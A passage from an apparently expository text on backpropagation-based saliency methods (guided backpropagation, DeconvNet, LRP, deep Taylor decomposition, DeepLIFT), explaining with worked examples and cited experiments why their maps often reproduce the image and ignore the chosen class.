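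Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, compared eight combinations of backward rules for ReLU and pooling layers. Object edges appeared only when the backward pass removed negative numbers, while the pooling switches made the pictures only slightly clearer. When they replaced the most active neuron with a random one, or with a random positive mixture of all the neurons, the pictures barely changed, particularly for deep layers. They concluded that the masks and switches recorded on the forward pass determine most of the picture.

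### Why random filters reproduce the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what these rules compute in a network that has learned nothing. Their network has an image, one layer of $N$ convolutional filters with ReLUs, and a layer of class logits. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image and $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter, the logit of class $k$ is

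$$f_k(x) = \sum_j \sum_i v_{ij}^{(k)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j).$$

All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. At patch $j$, guided backpropagation computes

$$s_j = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(v_{ij}^{(k)}\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\; w_i ,$$

and it then adds up the results for all patches at their places in the image. The sum contains only filters that fired on the patch, and each has a positive or zero coefficient.

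With many filters, the sum divided by $N$ is close to its expected value. The coefficients are independent of the filters, so that value is a product of two averages:

$$\frac{s_j}{N} \approx \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(v)]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbb{1}[w \cdot y_j > 0]\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|} .$$

The second average points along the patch because the filters that fire are spread evenly around the patch's direction. If the filters are drawn as arrows from one point in all directions, a filter fires when its arrow lies on the patch's side of the plane that passes through that point perpendicular to the patch. For every such arrow that leans away from the patch in one direction, another is equally likely to lean the opposite way, so the sideways parts cancel. The parts along the patch are all positive and add up. For example, with the patch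 (1, 1) and the filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the first two fire and sum to (1, 1).

The class affects the map only through the coefficients. Choosing "dog" instead of "cat" replaces one set of random coefficients with another, but the positive parts of both sets have the same average, so the map reproduces the image whichever class is chosen. However, the map gives every patch the same length, so a faint patch appears as strongly as a vivid one. The proof gets an exact copy by assuming that all patches in the image have equal length.

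The other two rules each lack one of the two ingredients.

| Method | Average coefficient | Average filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero | Along the patch | Zero |
| DeconvNet, no max-pooling | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Along the patch | Along the patch |

In a random network, the gradient's coefficients are negative as often as positive, so the weighted filters average to zero. DeconvNet's coefficients are never negative, but it includes filters that did not fire, and random filters from all directions also average to zero. Nie and colleagues prove that the random fluctuations left in both cases look approximately like Gaussian noise. For the gradient, noise is the correct result, because the logit of a random network depends on the pixels in this irregular way.

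### Small filters and max-pooling

The average is accurate only if there are enough filters for their size. By the bound Nie and colleagues use, the number needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows at most like $p/\epsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of weights in a filter. A three-by-three filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, and on the order of a thousand such filters bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit has a weight for every input number, so $p$ is about 150,000 for a 224-by-224 colour image, and the formula gives about 15 million units for the same error.

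Nie and colleagues' experiments with random networks agree with the general pattern. On a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat in a convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise in a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units. They then shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network and increased its hidden units to as many as 70,000, but the resulting picture was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

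The formula alone does not explain this last result, because it predicts a smaller error for the fully connected network. The 64 filters covered seven by seven pixels and had 147 weights each, so the ratio of weights per filter to number of filters was 2.3. The 70,000 fully connected units had 12,288 weights each, a ratio of only 0.18. Overlap between patches probably accounts for part of the difference. The filters moved two pixels at a time, so about twelve patches covered each pixel, and their errors partly cancel.

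Max-pooling gives DeconvNet an approximate version of the forward mask it lacks. On the backward pass, the switches in each pooling window send the signal only to the position with the largest output. If the outputs are 0, 1.5, 0 and 0.4, the signal goes to the second position. Positive outputs are always larger than zeros, so the signal goes to a position where the filter fired whenever there is one. However, the forward mask would also let the signal through at the position with output 0.4, and it would block the signal in a window where no filter fired, whereas the switches still select a position there. Nie and colleagues suggest that these differences cause the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures. When they added max-pooling to the random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise, while the gradient still produced noise.

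Adding layers changes little, because the values passed back to the first layer of a deep random network are still approximately independent and centred on zero, so the same averaging takes place there. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reproduced the input photograph in fine detail.

### What training changes

Trained filters do not point in all directions. Those in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain wall or sky activates few of them and is missing from the map. Higher layers filter out more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map of a trained network as a partial copy of the image and argue that the filtering is the same for every class.

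Their argument for the claim about trained networks is weaker than the proof for random weights. They plotted histograms of the weights of two randomly chosen neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found two very similar bell curves, and inferred that guided backpropagation from either neuron gives nearly the same map. But a histogram shows how often each weight occurs, not which input it belongs to, so two neurons with identical histograms could respond to opposite corners of the image. The claim therefore rests mainly on experiments.

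Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. The random network had learned no classes, yet its gradient maps also differed greatly between logits, so a large distance does not show that a map highlights evidence for a class. The small distances are more informative, because a map that stays the same for different logits cannot explain why the network preferred one class.

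They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. The photograph still showed a panda, but nothing in those two maps indicated why the network now classified it as a hat.

Experiments with partly trained networks show which layers filter the background out of a guided backpropagation map. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they included more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, loading them into the fully connected layers, which turn the features into class scores, made almost no difference. In a second series, they randomized one layer of an otherwise trained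 network. A random first layer blurred the map, a random layer in the third block brought back much of the background, and a random layer in the fifth block left the map clean.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, independently tested class sensitivity on VGG-16. Using a measure from Rebuffi and colleagues, they correlated each image's map for the highest-scoring class with its map for the lowest-scoring one. They also ran a pointing game on photographs with several kinds of objects, in which a map succeeds if its brightest pixel lies on an object of the class it is meant to explain. In a restricted version, they used the map for the top class for every object in the image. If accuracy is the same in both versions, the choice of class makes no difference to where the maps point. RectGrad,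 another method in the table, passes a number back only if its product with the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. Khakzar and colleagues modified it to also pass back numbers whose products are large and negative.

| Method | Negative numbers | Correlation between classes | Pointing accuracy | Accuracy with the top class's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Dropped | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
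| Gradient | Kept | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | Dropped | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| RectGrad, modified | Kept if large | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |

The methods in each pair differ only in how they treat negative numbers, so the comparison isolates the cause well. The same effect appears in Grad-CAM, which does not pass through all the layers. Its correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69 when Khakzar and colleagues removed the signs from the weighted feature maps before adding them up.

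However, keeping negative numbers does not guarantee a class-specific map. Khakzar and colleagues still found the gradient's maps insensitive to the class on many images, and noted that earlier studies disagree on this point. Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported that the gradient of a trained network highlights whatever object is in the foreground, whichever class is chosen. With the help of a standard segmentation program, they used the gradient and a method much like guided backpropagation to separate foreground objects from their backgrounds almost as well as the best systems of the time. Maps of a trained network can therefore contain information about where objects are, even if they do not explain the choice of class.

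### Class information in the size of the scores

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, dispute the claim that guided backpropagation is unrelated to the network's decision. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on photographs that contain several kinds of objects and computed a map for each class present. The maps for two classes were zero in almost exactly the same places, as the theory of Nie and colleagues suggests. But the difference between their average scores, divided by the larger average, ranged from 0 to 0.8. Researchers usually scale each map to the same brightness range before showing it, which hides such differences.

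This measurement is consistent with the theory, because two maps can differ in average score and still point to the same pixels. If the map for "cat" has the scores (4, 2, 0) and the map for "dog" has (1, 0.5, 0), the averages are 2 and 0.5, so the relative difference is 0.75, but the maps are identical after scaling. In Nie and colleagues' approximation for trained networks, the map of every class is the same partial copy of the image, multiplied by the sum of that class's positive weights, and they remove this factor by scaling.

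The remedy that Gu and Tresp propose provides stronger evidence. They divide each map by its total, separately for each colour, subtract the other class's map, and keep the positive values. If two maps differ only in scale, nothing remains. If the scaled maps are (0.6, 0.4, 0) for "cat" and (0.4, 0.6, 0) for "dog", the result for "cat" is (0.2, 0, 0), so the original maps must have contained some information about location.

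On a picture of a vulture, the subtracted map highlighted the head when an attack failed to change the network's answer, and the wings when the attack changed it to "kite". The ordinary guided backpropagation map looked the same in both cases. Gu and Tresp then altered the highest-scoring pixels in images that had fooled the network. Accuracy recovered more with their maps than with those of the other methods, which suggests that the differences between classes are not just noise. They also report that the gradient maps of clean and attacked images looked alike, whereas Nie and colleagues saw a large change in the gradient map of the panda. Both comparisons were made by eye, so neither is conclusive.

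Two maps with a correlation of 0.99 can still differ slightly, and subtraction can reveal the difference, but it isn't visible in the ordinary map. Gu and Tresp say that their method explains the difference between two logits, but this is exactly true only for gradients. Suppose an active neuron gets −2 back from the "cat" logit and −4 from the "dog" logit. It counts against both classes, but less against "cat", so it favours "cat" over "dog" by 2. Guided backpropagation loses this evidence because it sets both numbers to zero before the subtraction.

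### Input information and the decision

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that such maps resemble the input, and try to turn the resemblance into an argument for them. In their view, the maps represent "the input information used in decision-making" and are not scores of importance. Their theory covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad and some of the rules that send relevance backward. All of these discard terms in a way that brings the returning numbers closer to the activations of the layer below. Zheng and colleagues measure the closeness of a map $R$ to the image $x$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

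$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{R \cdot x}{\|R\|\,\|x\|},$$

which they call alignment.

Zheng and colleagues first prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer, all these methods approximately return the input. The proof requires only that the weights point in every direction with equal probability, so it is more general than the result of Nie and colleagues. Their second theorem explains why the effect continues through many layers. If the numbers that return to a layer match its activations, the result one layer down aligns better with that layer's input than if the numbers were random. For example, with the patch (3, 4) and the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations are 3 and 4. Using them as coefficients gives exactly (3, 4), while equal coefficients give (1, 1), which points in a slightly different direction. The second theorem assumes that the filters are perpendicular to one another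 and equally long. Zheng and colleagues found that in VGG-16, random weights come close to meeting this assumption, but trained weights are further from it.

The first theorem is hard to reconcile with their interpretation. In a random network, the map contains the whole photograph, including the background, whichever logit the user chooses. The network "uses" all of this information only in the sense that every patch activates some filters and so affects the logits. Information in this sense is whatever passes through the active neurons, and it does not include the weights that make the photograph count as a cat rather than a dog. Alignment with the input was also higher for random networks than for trained ones, so a closer match does not indicate a better explanation.

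Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass either from the most active tenth of a layer's neurons or from the least active tenth of those that were active at all. The resulting maps differed for lower layers but became the same for higher ones. They cite this as evidence against Binder and colleagues' proposal that strong activations keep the maps stable. The result also raises a problem for their own account, because the strongest and weakest active neurons in a high layer presumably do not contribute equally to a decision, yet the map does not show which group produced it.

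In another test, they removed weights instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in the fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. Much of the picture disappeared, and they conclude that the maps are not inherently insensitive to the weights. This is true, but an average over few connections is poor whatever those connections have learned, so we would expect the same result if the maps were copies of the image.

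The most direct test of whether a map contains the information the network uses is to feed the map to the network in place of the image. Zheng and colleagues did this with guided backpropagation maps and an 18-layer network that classifies small photographs with 92.47% accuracy, and measured how much the features behind the chosen class changed. The results formed two groups, one in which the map largely preserved those features and one in which it did not. The network's original answers were more often correct in the first group. However, a partial copy of a clear photograph would also tend to preserve these features, and networks are more likely to classify clear photographs correctly. Feeding in the output of an edge detector, or a map computed with random weights, would show whether the trained network's map adds anything.

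The test was repeated on networks with backdoors, which an attacker plants during training so that any image containing a hidden trigger gets the attacker's chosen class. The map was enough to preserve the decision for two kinds of attack, BadNet and Dynamic, but not for two others, InputAware and WaNet. InputAware and WaNet both make the trigger depend on the rest of the picture, and WaNet works by slightly warping the image. A small added pattern like BadNet's would survive in almost any copy of the image that keeps edges, so the map's success on BadNet is weak evidence that it isolates the cause of the decision.

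The features that training removes from the map are more useful than those that remain. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from the activations of successive layers and found that colour disappears in the lower layers and background in the higher ones. They used a series of these maps to examine a photograph of a magnifying glass that the network had classified as a bathtub. Colour and background faded from layer to layer, while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. They concluded that the drain and the figure had misled the network. The maps can suggest this hypothesis, but testing it requires covering the drain and checking whether the classification changes.

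## Backward rules that redistribute relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts its backward pass with the logit itself and divides it up. If the logit for "cat" is 3, there is a relevance of 3 to distribute, and each neuron splits what it receives among the neurons below it until every pixel has a score. Bach and colleagues required the total to stay the same from layer to layer:

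$$f_k(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p .$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in one layer, $R_i$ the relevance of neuron $i$ in the layer below, and $R_p$ the relevance of pixel $p$. This conservation rule makes the pixel scores add up to the logit, but it does not specify how a neuron should divide its relevance, and the versions of LRP do this differently.

### Dividing relevance by contribution

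A neuron adds up the products $h_i w_{ij}$, where $h_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ below it and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. The basic version of LRP, the z-rule, gives each lower neuron the fraction of this sum that it supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} h_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

In the small "cat" network on the input (2, 1), only the first hidden neuron is active, so it receives all the relevance, 3. Its sum is 2 − 1 = 1, where the first input contributes 2 and the second contributes −1. Multiplying these contributions by 3 gives the scores (6, −3), which add up to the logit.

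The gradient on this input is (3, −3), so multiplying it by the input also gives (6, −3). The two methods always agree in a ReLU network without biases. To see why, suppose that the relevance of every neuron in some layer equals its output times the logit's gradient at that neuron, $R_j = h_j g_j$. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the logit and the gradient is 1. The output of an active neuron is exactly the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel and leave

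$$R_i = h_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = h_i g_i .$$

The last step is the chain rule. The property therefore passes down layer by layer to the pixels. Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on, just as the ReLU mask removes them from the gradient. (If the denominator also includes the neuron's bias, the argument still works, but the bias then absorbs some of the relevance.)

Sixt and colleagues accordingly count the z-rule as a gradient method. It has the completeness of gradient times input, and also its noise.

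### Keeping only the positive contributions

A further rule by Bach and colleagues treats positive and negative contributions separately. With $z_{ij} = h_i w_{ij}$, and with $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for its positive and negative parts, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

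The condition on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keeps the total relevance constant. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ drops the negative contributions and gives the z⁺-rule. The Alzheimer's researchers mentioned at the start used this rule, and a separate method called excitation backpropagation also relies on it.

On the input (2, 1), the z⁺-rule gives (3, 0), because only the first input contributed positively to the active neuron. In the two-pixel model with the glare, the input (2.5, 2) gives (0.5, 0), which happens to be the signal. But if the glare is −2, the input is (−1.5, −2), and only the second pixel contributes positively, so it gets the whole 0.5 although it holds none of the quantity.

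Conservation cannot justify the z⁺-rule, because too many relevance maps are conservative. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two absurd examples, one that spreads the logit evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both are conservative and positive, meaning that no pixel has a negative score. Montavon and colleagues treat positivity as desirable but acknowledge that it presupposes that no pixel counts as evidence against the class.

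Their justification for the z⁺-rule comes from Taylor's theorem. A user picks a root point $\tilde x$, an input on which the function is zero, and approximates the output by

$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(\tilde x)\,(x_p - \tilde x_p) .$$

Each term of the Taylor expansion is the relevance of one pixel. For a building detector, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred, so that only the building's pixels differ. Such a point is hard to find for a whole network, so deep Taylor decomposition applies Taylor's theorem to one neuron at a time, where a formula gives the root point, and passes the results backward.

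The choice of root determines the rule. For example, the neuron that computes $x_1 - x_2$ outputs 1 on the earlier input (2, 1), and every point with $x_1 = x_2$ is a root.

| How to choose the root | Root point | Shares of the two inputs | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set all inputs to zero | (0, 0) | 2, −1 | z-rule |
| Lower all inputs, those with positive weights faster | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33, −0.33 | γ-rule, with γ = 1 |
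| Take the nearest root | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | w²-rule |
| Lower only the inputs with positive weights | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | z⁺-rule |

In all four divisions, the shares add up to 1. Montavon and colleagues prefer the z⁺-rule for layers that follow a ReLU, because ReLU outputs can't be negative and the search for a root stays within the range of possible inputs. For pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum value, they derive a similar rule that uses both limits.

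They tested the rules on images of two handwritten digits side by side. A network with 400 hidden neurons had to detect whether one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the other digit was a distractor. Most of the relevance fell on the digit the network had to detect. But the network had only one hidden layer and one output, so the experiment did not test the rules in a deep network or when the user asks about another class.

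### What happens over many layers

Once the forward pass is complete, all the fractions in the z⁺-rule are fixed numbers. The backward step through layer $l$ is then a multiplication by a matrix $Z_l^+$, in which column $j$ records how neuron $j$ divides its relevance. The whole map is

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ v ,$$

where $v$ has the logit at the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. None of the matrices has a negative entry, and a column adds up to 1 if its neuron received any positive contribution.

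Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 as more factors are multiplied in, apart from some exceptions. The columns of a rank-1 matrix are all multiples of a single vector $c$, so the matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$ and

$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c .$$

The part in brackets is one number, so any choice of $v$ gives the same map $c$ on a different scale. The later layers are at the right-hand end of the product, and once the earlier factors have come close to rank 1, the later ones can only rescale the map. Scaling the map's brightness for display removes even that effect.

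For a small example, suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same backward matrix,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the two neurons at the top stand for "cat" and "dog". With a relevance of 1 at the chosen class, the map for "cat" is the first column of the product and the map for "dog" is the second.

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cosine of the angle between them |
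|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each layer divides the difference between the maps by five. If one of the two 0.4s becomes −0.4, the columns are perpendicular and remain so however many times the matrix is multiplied by itself. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, though, products of random matrices with negative entries still converged when those entries were small enough relative to the positive ones.

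The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones. These mixtures have no negative coefficients, so they lie between the old columns and the widest angle cannot grow. The angle must shrink to zero, because if it settled at a larger value, further mixing would keep raising its cosine by at least a fixed factor, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. The argument requires the matrices to approach a limit, and it fails if that limit has a column of zeros or two perpendicular columns. The identity matrix, for example, has perpendicular columns and mixes nothing.

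Fully connected layers satisfy the conditions. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring locations, so their products converge more slowly across the whole image. A convolution with a one-by-one filter doesn't mix locations, so convergence happens separately at each location. The theorem also describes an infinite product, whereas VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating every filter as one by one. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns of each product pointed in the same direction up to rounding error.

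### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested trained networks on 200 ImageNet photographs. In one illustration, they used the z⁺-rule to explain VGG-16's logits for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. The two maps look identical. After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of absolute differences) was 0.000371.

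They then compared, for every photograph, the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The methods fell into the same two groups when the researchers randomized VGG-16's weights from the last layer to the first. Maps from the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. The grouping was the same for ResNet-50.

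Randomizing the last layer sometimes turned a z⁺ map into its negative. The theory accounts for this, because a random last layer can produce a negative logit, and the sign of the logit determines the sign of the whole map. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity.

These comparisons show that information disappears, but not where in the backward pass. To find where, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at some layer with a list of random numbers, propagate it back to the input, and repeat with other random lists. At each layer on the way, they measure the cosine between the results. If the cosine approaches 1, the layers in between have erased the differences between the random lists. They used five random lists for each of the 200 photographs, which gave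 1,000 paths through the layers.

Every method except the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached a median cosine of at least 0.99. The z⁺-rule exceeded 0.999999 in a six-layer network for small photographs, so convergence does not require a very deep network. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also converged, as did the αβ-rule with its usual setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, despite its negative entries. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, the αβ-rule converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

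In convolutional layers, the measure compares directions separately at each location, so relevance could still move from one part of the image to another even when the value is near 1. The comparison of random logits shows that this hardly happens with the z⁺-rule, since the whole map barely changed.

Sixt and colleagues suggest why more practitioners had not noticed the problem. Standard datasets mostly show one kind of object per image, so nobody has reason to ask for a second map, and a strange explanation is easy to blame on the network. They also concede that the maps may be good enough for some purposes. In the brain scans, local low-level features predict Alzheimer's disease and the disease affects the whole brain, so a map would miss little conflicting evidence.

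The limitation matters more for photographs. The map mostly shows what the early layers respond to, though it isn't arbitrary, because the vector $c$ still depends on the image and on those layers' weights. Sixt and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks classify a cat-shaped object with an elephant's texture as an elephant. Yet the maps tend to highlight contours.

### How DeepLIFT avoids the problem

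DeepLIFT also keeps positive and negative contributions apart, but it lets each affect the other. For an input whose value is above its baseline value, Sixt and colleagues write its rule at a linear layer as

$$r_l^+ = (W^+)^T r_{l+1}^+ + (W^-)^T r_{l+1}^- ,$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and the negative weights, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two kinds of signal. The second term matters most here. Suppose a neuron that detects dog collars has a signal of −4 for "cat", and a pixel is connected to it with a weight of −0.5. The pixel receives +2, because brightening it weakens the collar detector and so helps "cat". The z⁺-rule has no way to represent evidence against a piece of counterevidence.

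To test whether this mixing explained DeepLIFT's success, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In the altered version, positive signals pass only through positive weights and negative signals only through negative weights. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. The negative chain becomes one too, because the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries. In theory, both chains should therefore converge, and the altered method was among the fastest to do so. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, since the two versions differ only in the mixing. We can infer little from it about whether DeepLIFT's scores are right. On the two pixels with the glare, with a black baseline, DeepLIFT still gives (2.5, −2).

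SplitLRP, a recent method by Zimmermann and Loho, rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks that have only non-negative weights. Each neuron then has two values, and subtracting one from the other gives its original activation. SplitLRP sends relevance backward from the first of the two networks. The basic rule suffices because there are no negative contributions to discard, but the backward matrices are still non-negative.

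Zimmermann and Loho then randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after. They used three of the measures from Adebayo and colleagues' tests, with signed scores for the rank correlation. A value near 1 means the map stayed the same.

| Method | Edge directions | Rank correlation | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, computed at layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
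| SplitLRP, computed at layer 26 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.446 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |

SplitLRP's pixels kept almost exactly the same order, although structural similarity suggested that it was more sensitive to the weights than DeepLIFT. Rescaling a map changes its brightness and contrast, which affect structural similarity, but does not change the ranking of its pixels. Both results are therefore what one would expect if the last layers affected only the map's scale.

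Zimmermann and Loho blame the very large gradients that build up when all weights are non-negative. The rank-1 theorem seems a better explanation, because LRP keeps the total relevance the same at every layer, which prevents it from exploding. They point this out themselves when explaining why SplitLRP needs no extra stabilization in its backward pass.

The brightest pixel in the layer-26 version still fell on the object in 87.1% of the test images, compared with 68.0% for a standard form of LRP computed at the input.

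### Repairs for class insensitivity

Several researchers had noticed that maps for different classes looked alike before anyone explained why. Gu and colleagues (2018) attributed the similarity to missing ReLU masks and pooling switches, but Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. As a remedy, Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which takes the map for the chosen class and subtracts a single map for all the other classes together. Gu and Tresp later applied the same kind of subtraction to guided backpropagation.

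In the three-layer example with the matrix $A$, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map leaves (0.008, 0), so the first pixel favours "cat". But with about eleven layers instead of three, the difference falls below the precision of ordinary 32-bit numbers, and subtraction can't recover it. Sixt and colleagues say that the results of contrastive LRP resemble the nearly empty difference between their cat and dog maps, and conclude that the underlying problem remains.

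Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the subtraction at the start, in the last fully connected layer. It subtracts a second matrix from the usual positive one, computed in the same way but with the signs of the weights reversed. Neurons that count against the class therefore begin with negative relevance. Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class. But every layer below still uses the z⁺-rule, and they expect that the maps would lose this sensitivity in a network with more fully connected layers.

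Composite rules go further by changing the rule for a whole group of layers. They apply the z-rule to the fully connected layers, where mixing is strongest, and a rule such as z⁺ to the convolutional ones. This partly works, since the maps for VGG-16 change when the weights or the class change. But Sixt and Landgraf (2022) report in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the change is coarse. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 locations, the later layers can make each cell of an 8-by-8 grid brighter or darker, but the details inside a cell stay the same. Such a map may show that the network's answer depends more on the dog's head than on the cat's, but it can't show which details of the head made the difference, even though its fine lines suggest that it does.

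On ResNet-50, even the coarse adjustment is mostly lost. The network averages its last feature maps over the whole image, so the backward pass sends the same gradient to every location in those maps. The layers just below have only 7×7 locations, and a few 3×3 filters are enough to mix them all.

### Replies from LRP's defenders

Some of LRP's inventors questioned the randomization test, arguing that strong activations should remain influential under random weights. That argument does not apply to the cat and dog maps, which came from an unaltered network. Arras and colleagues (2022) replied more directly that explanations from deep Taylor decomposition do not have the reported problems. Their evidence came from CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. Sixt and Landgraf repeated part of the work and found that the z⁺ maps for the correct answer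 and for a wrong one looked the same. They add that the dispute shows how hard it is to judge explanations by experiment.

Zheng and colleagues accept that the maps ignore the later layers, but attribute this to the maps' alignment with the input. They object that the rank-1 theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because its matrices have negative entries, yet the method behaves similarly. Sixt and colleagues had already said that guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, so the objection counts against the theorem only if all these methods must fail for the same reason.

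Their second objection is that removing most of the later weights changed the maps, whereas they read the theorem as predicting no change whatever happens to those weights. But the theorem excludes matrices with empty or perpendicular columns, which matrices made up almost entirely of zeros are likely to have. The two explanations also seem compatible. Under the theorem, the maps for all classes end up pointing in one direction, and alignment gives an idea of which direction that is.

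### Whether the theory supports the rules

Supporters of LRP have often cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust the method. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 review that credits LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method", and examine whether the theory justifies this claim.

For a ReLU network, the first-order Taylor formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the same neurons are active. These regions are often tiny, and their number can grow exponentially with depth. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer, which was supposed to make good root points easier to find, does not enlarge the region from which they can be chosen.

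The original paper requires biases to be zero or negative, which is meant to guarantee a root at the origin. This requirement is not enough. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is zero at $x = 0$, but its slope there is also zero, so expanding around that point would give an input of 3 no relevance, although the output is 2.

What the theory yields within the allowed region depends on how the root points behave. If they stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the recursive procedure reduces to

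$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f_k(x) \odot (x - \tilde x) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Apart from the constant term, this is the gradient times the distance from the root, and with a root at zero it is gradient times input. Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient, so this case gains nothing.

If the root points move with the input, the result can be almost anything. Suppose a neuron has the output $a$, the logit rises by $g$ for each unit of $a$, and the neuron's relevance is $g\,(a - \tilde a)$. On a given image, $a$ is 2 and the root $\tilde a$ is 1, so the relevance is $g$. The next step down uses the slope of this relevance, which depends on how $\tilde a$ changes with $a$. If the root stays at 1, the slope is $g$. If it always stays one unit below $a$, the slope is 0, and no relevance reaches the pixels through this neuron.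 If it moves by the same amount as $a$ in the opposite direction, the slope is $2g$. The network, the image and the root's value on that image are the same in all three cases. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. The recommended rules narrow the choice, but the theory does not explain why those rules are the correct ones.

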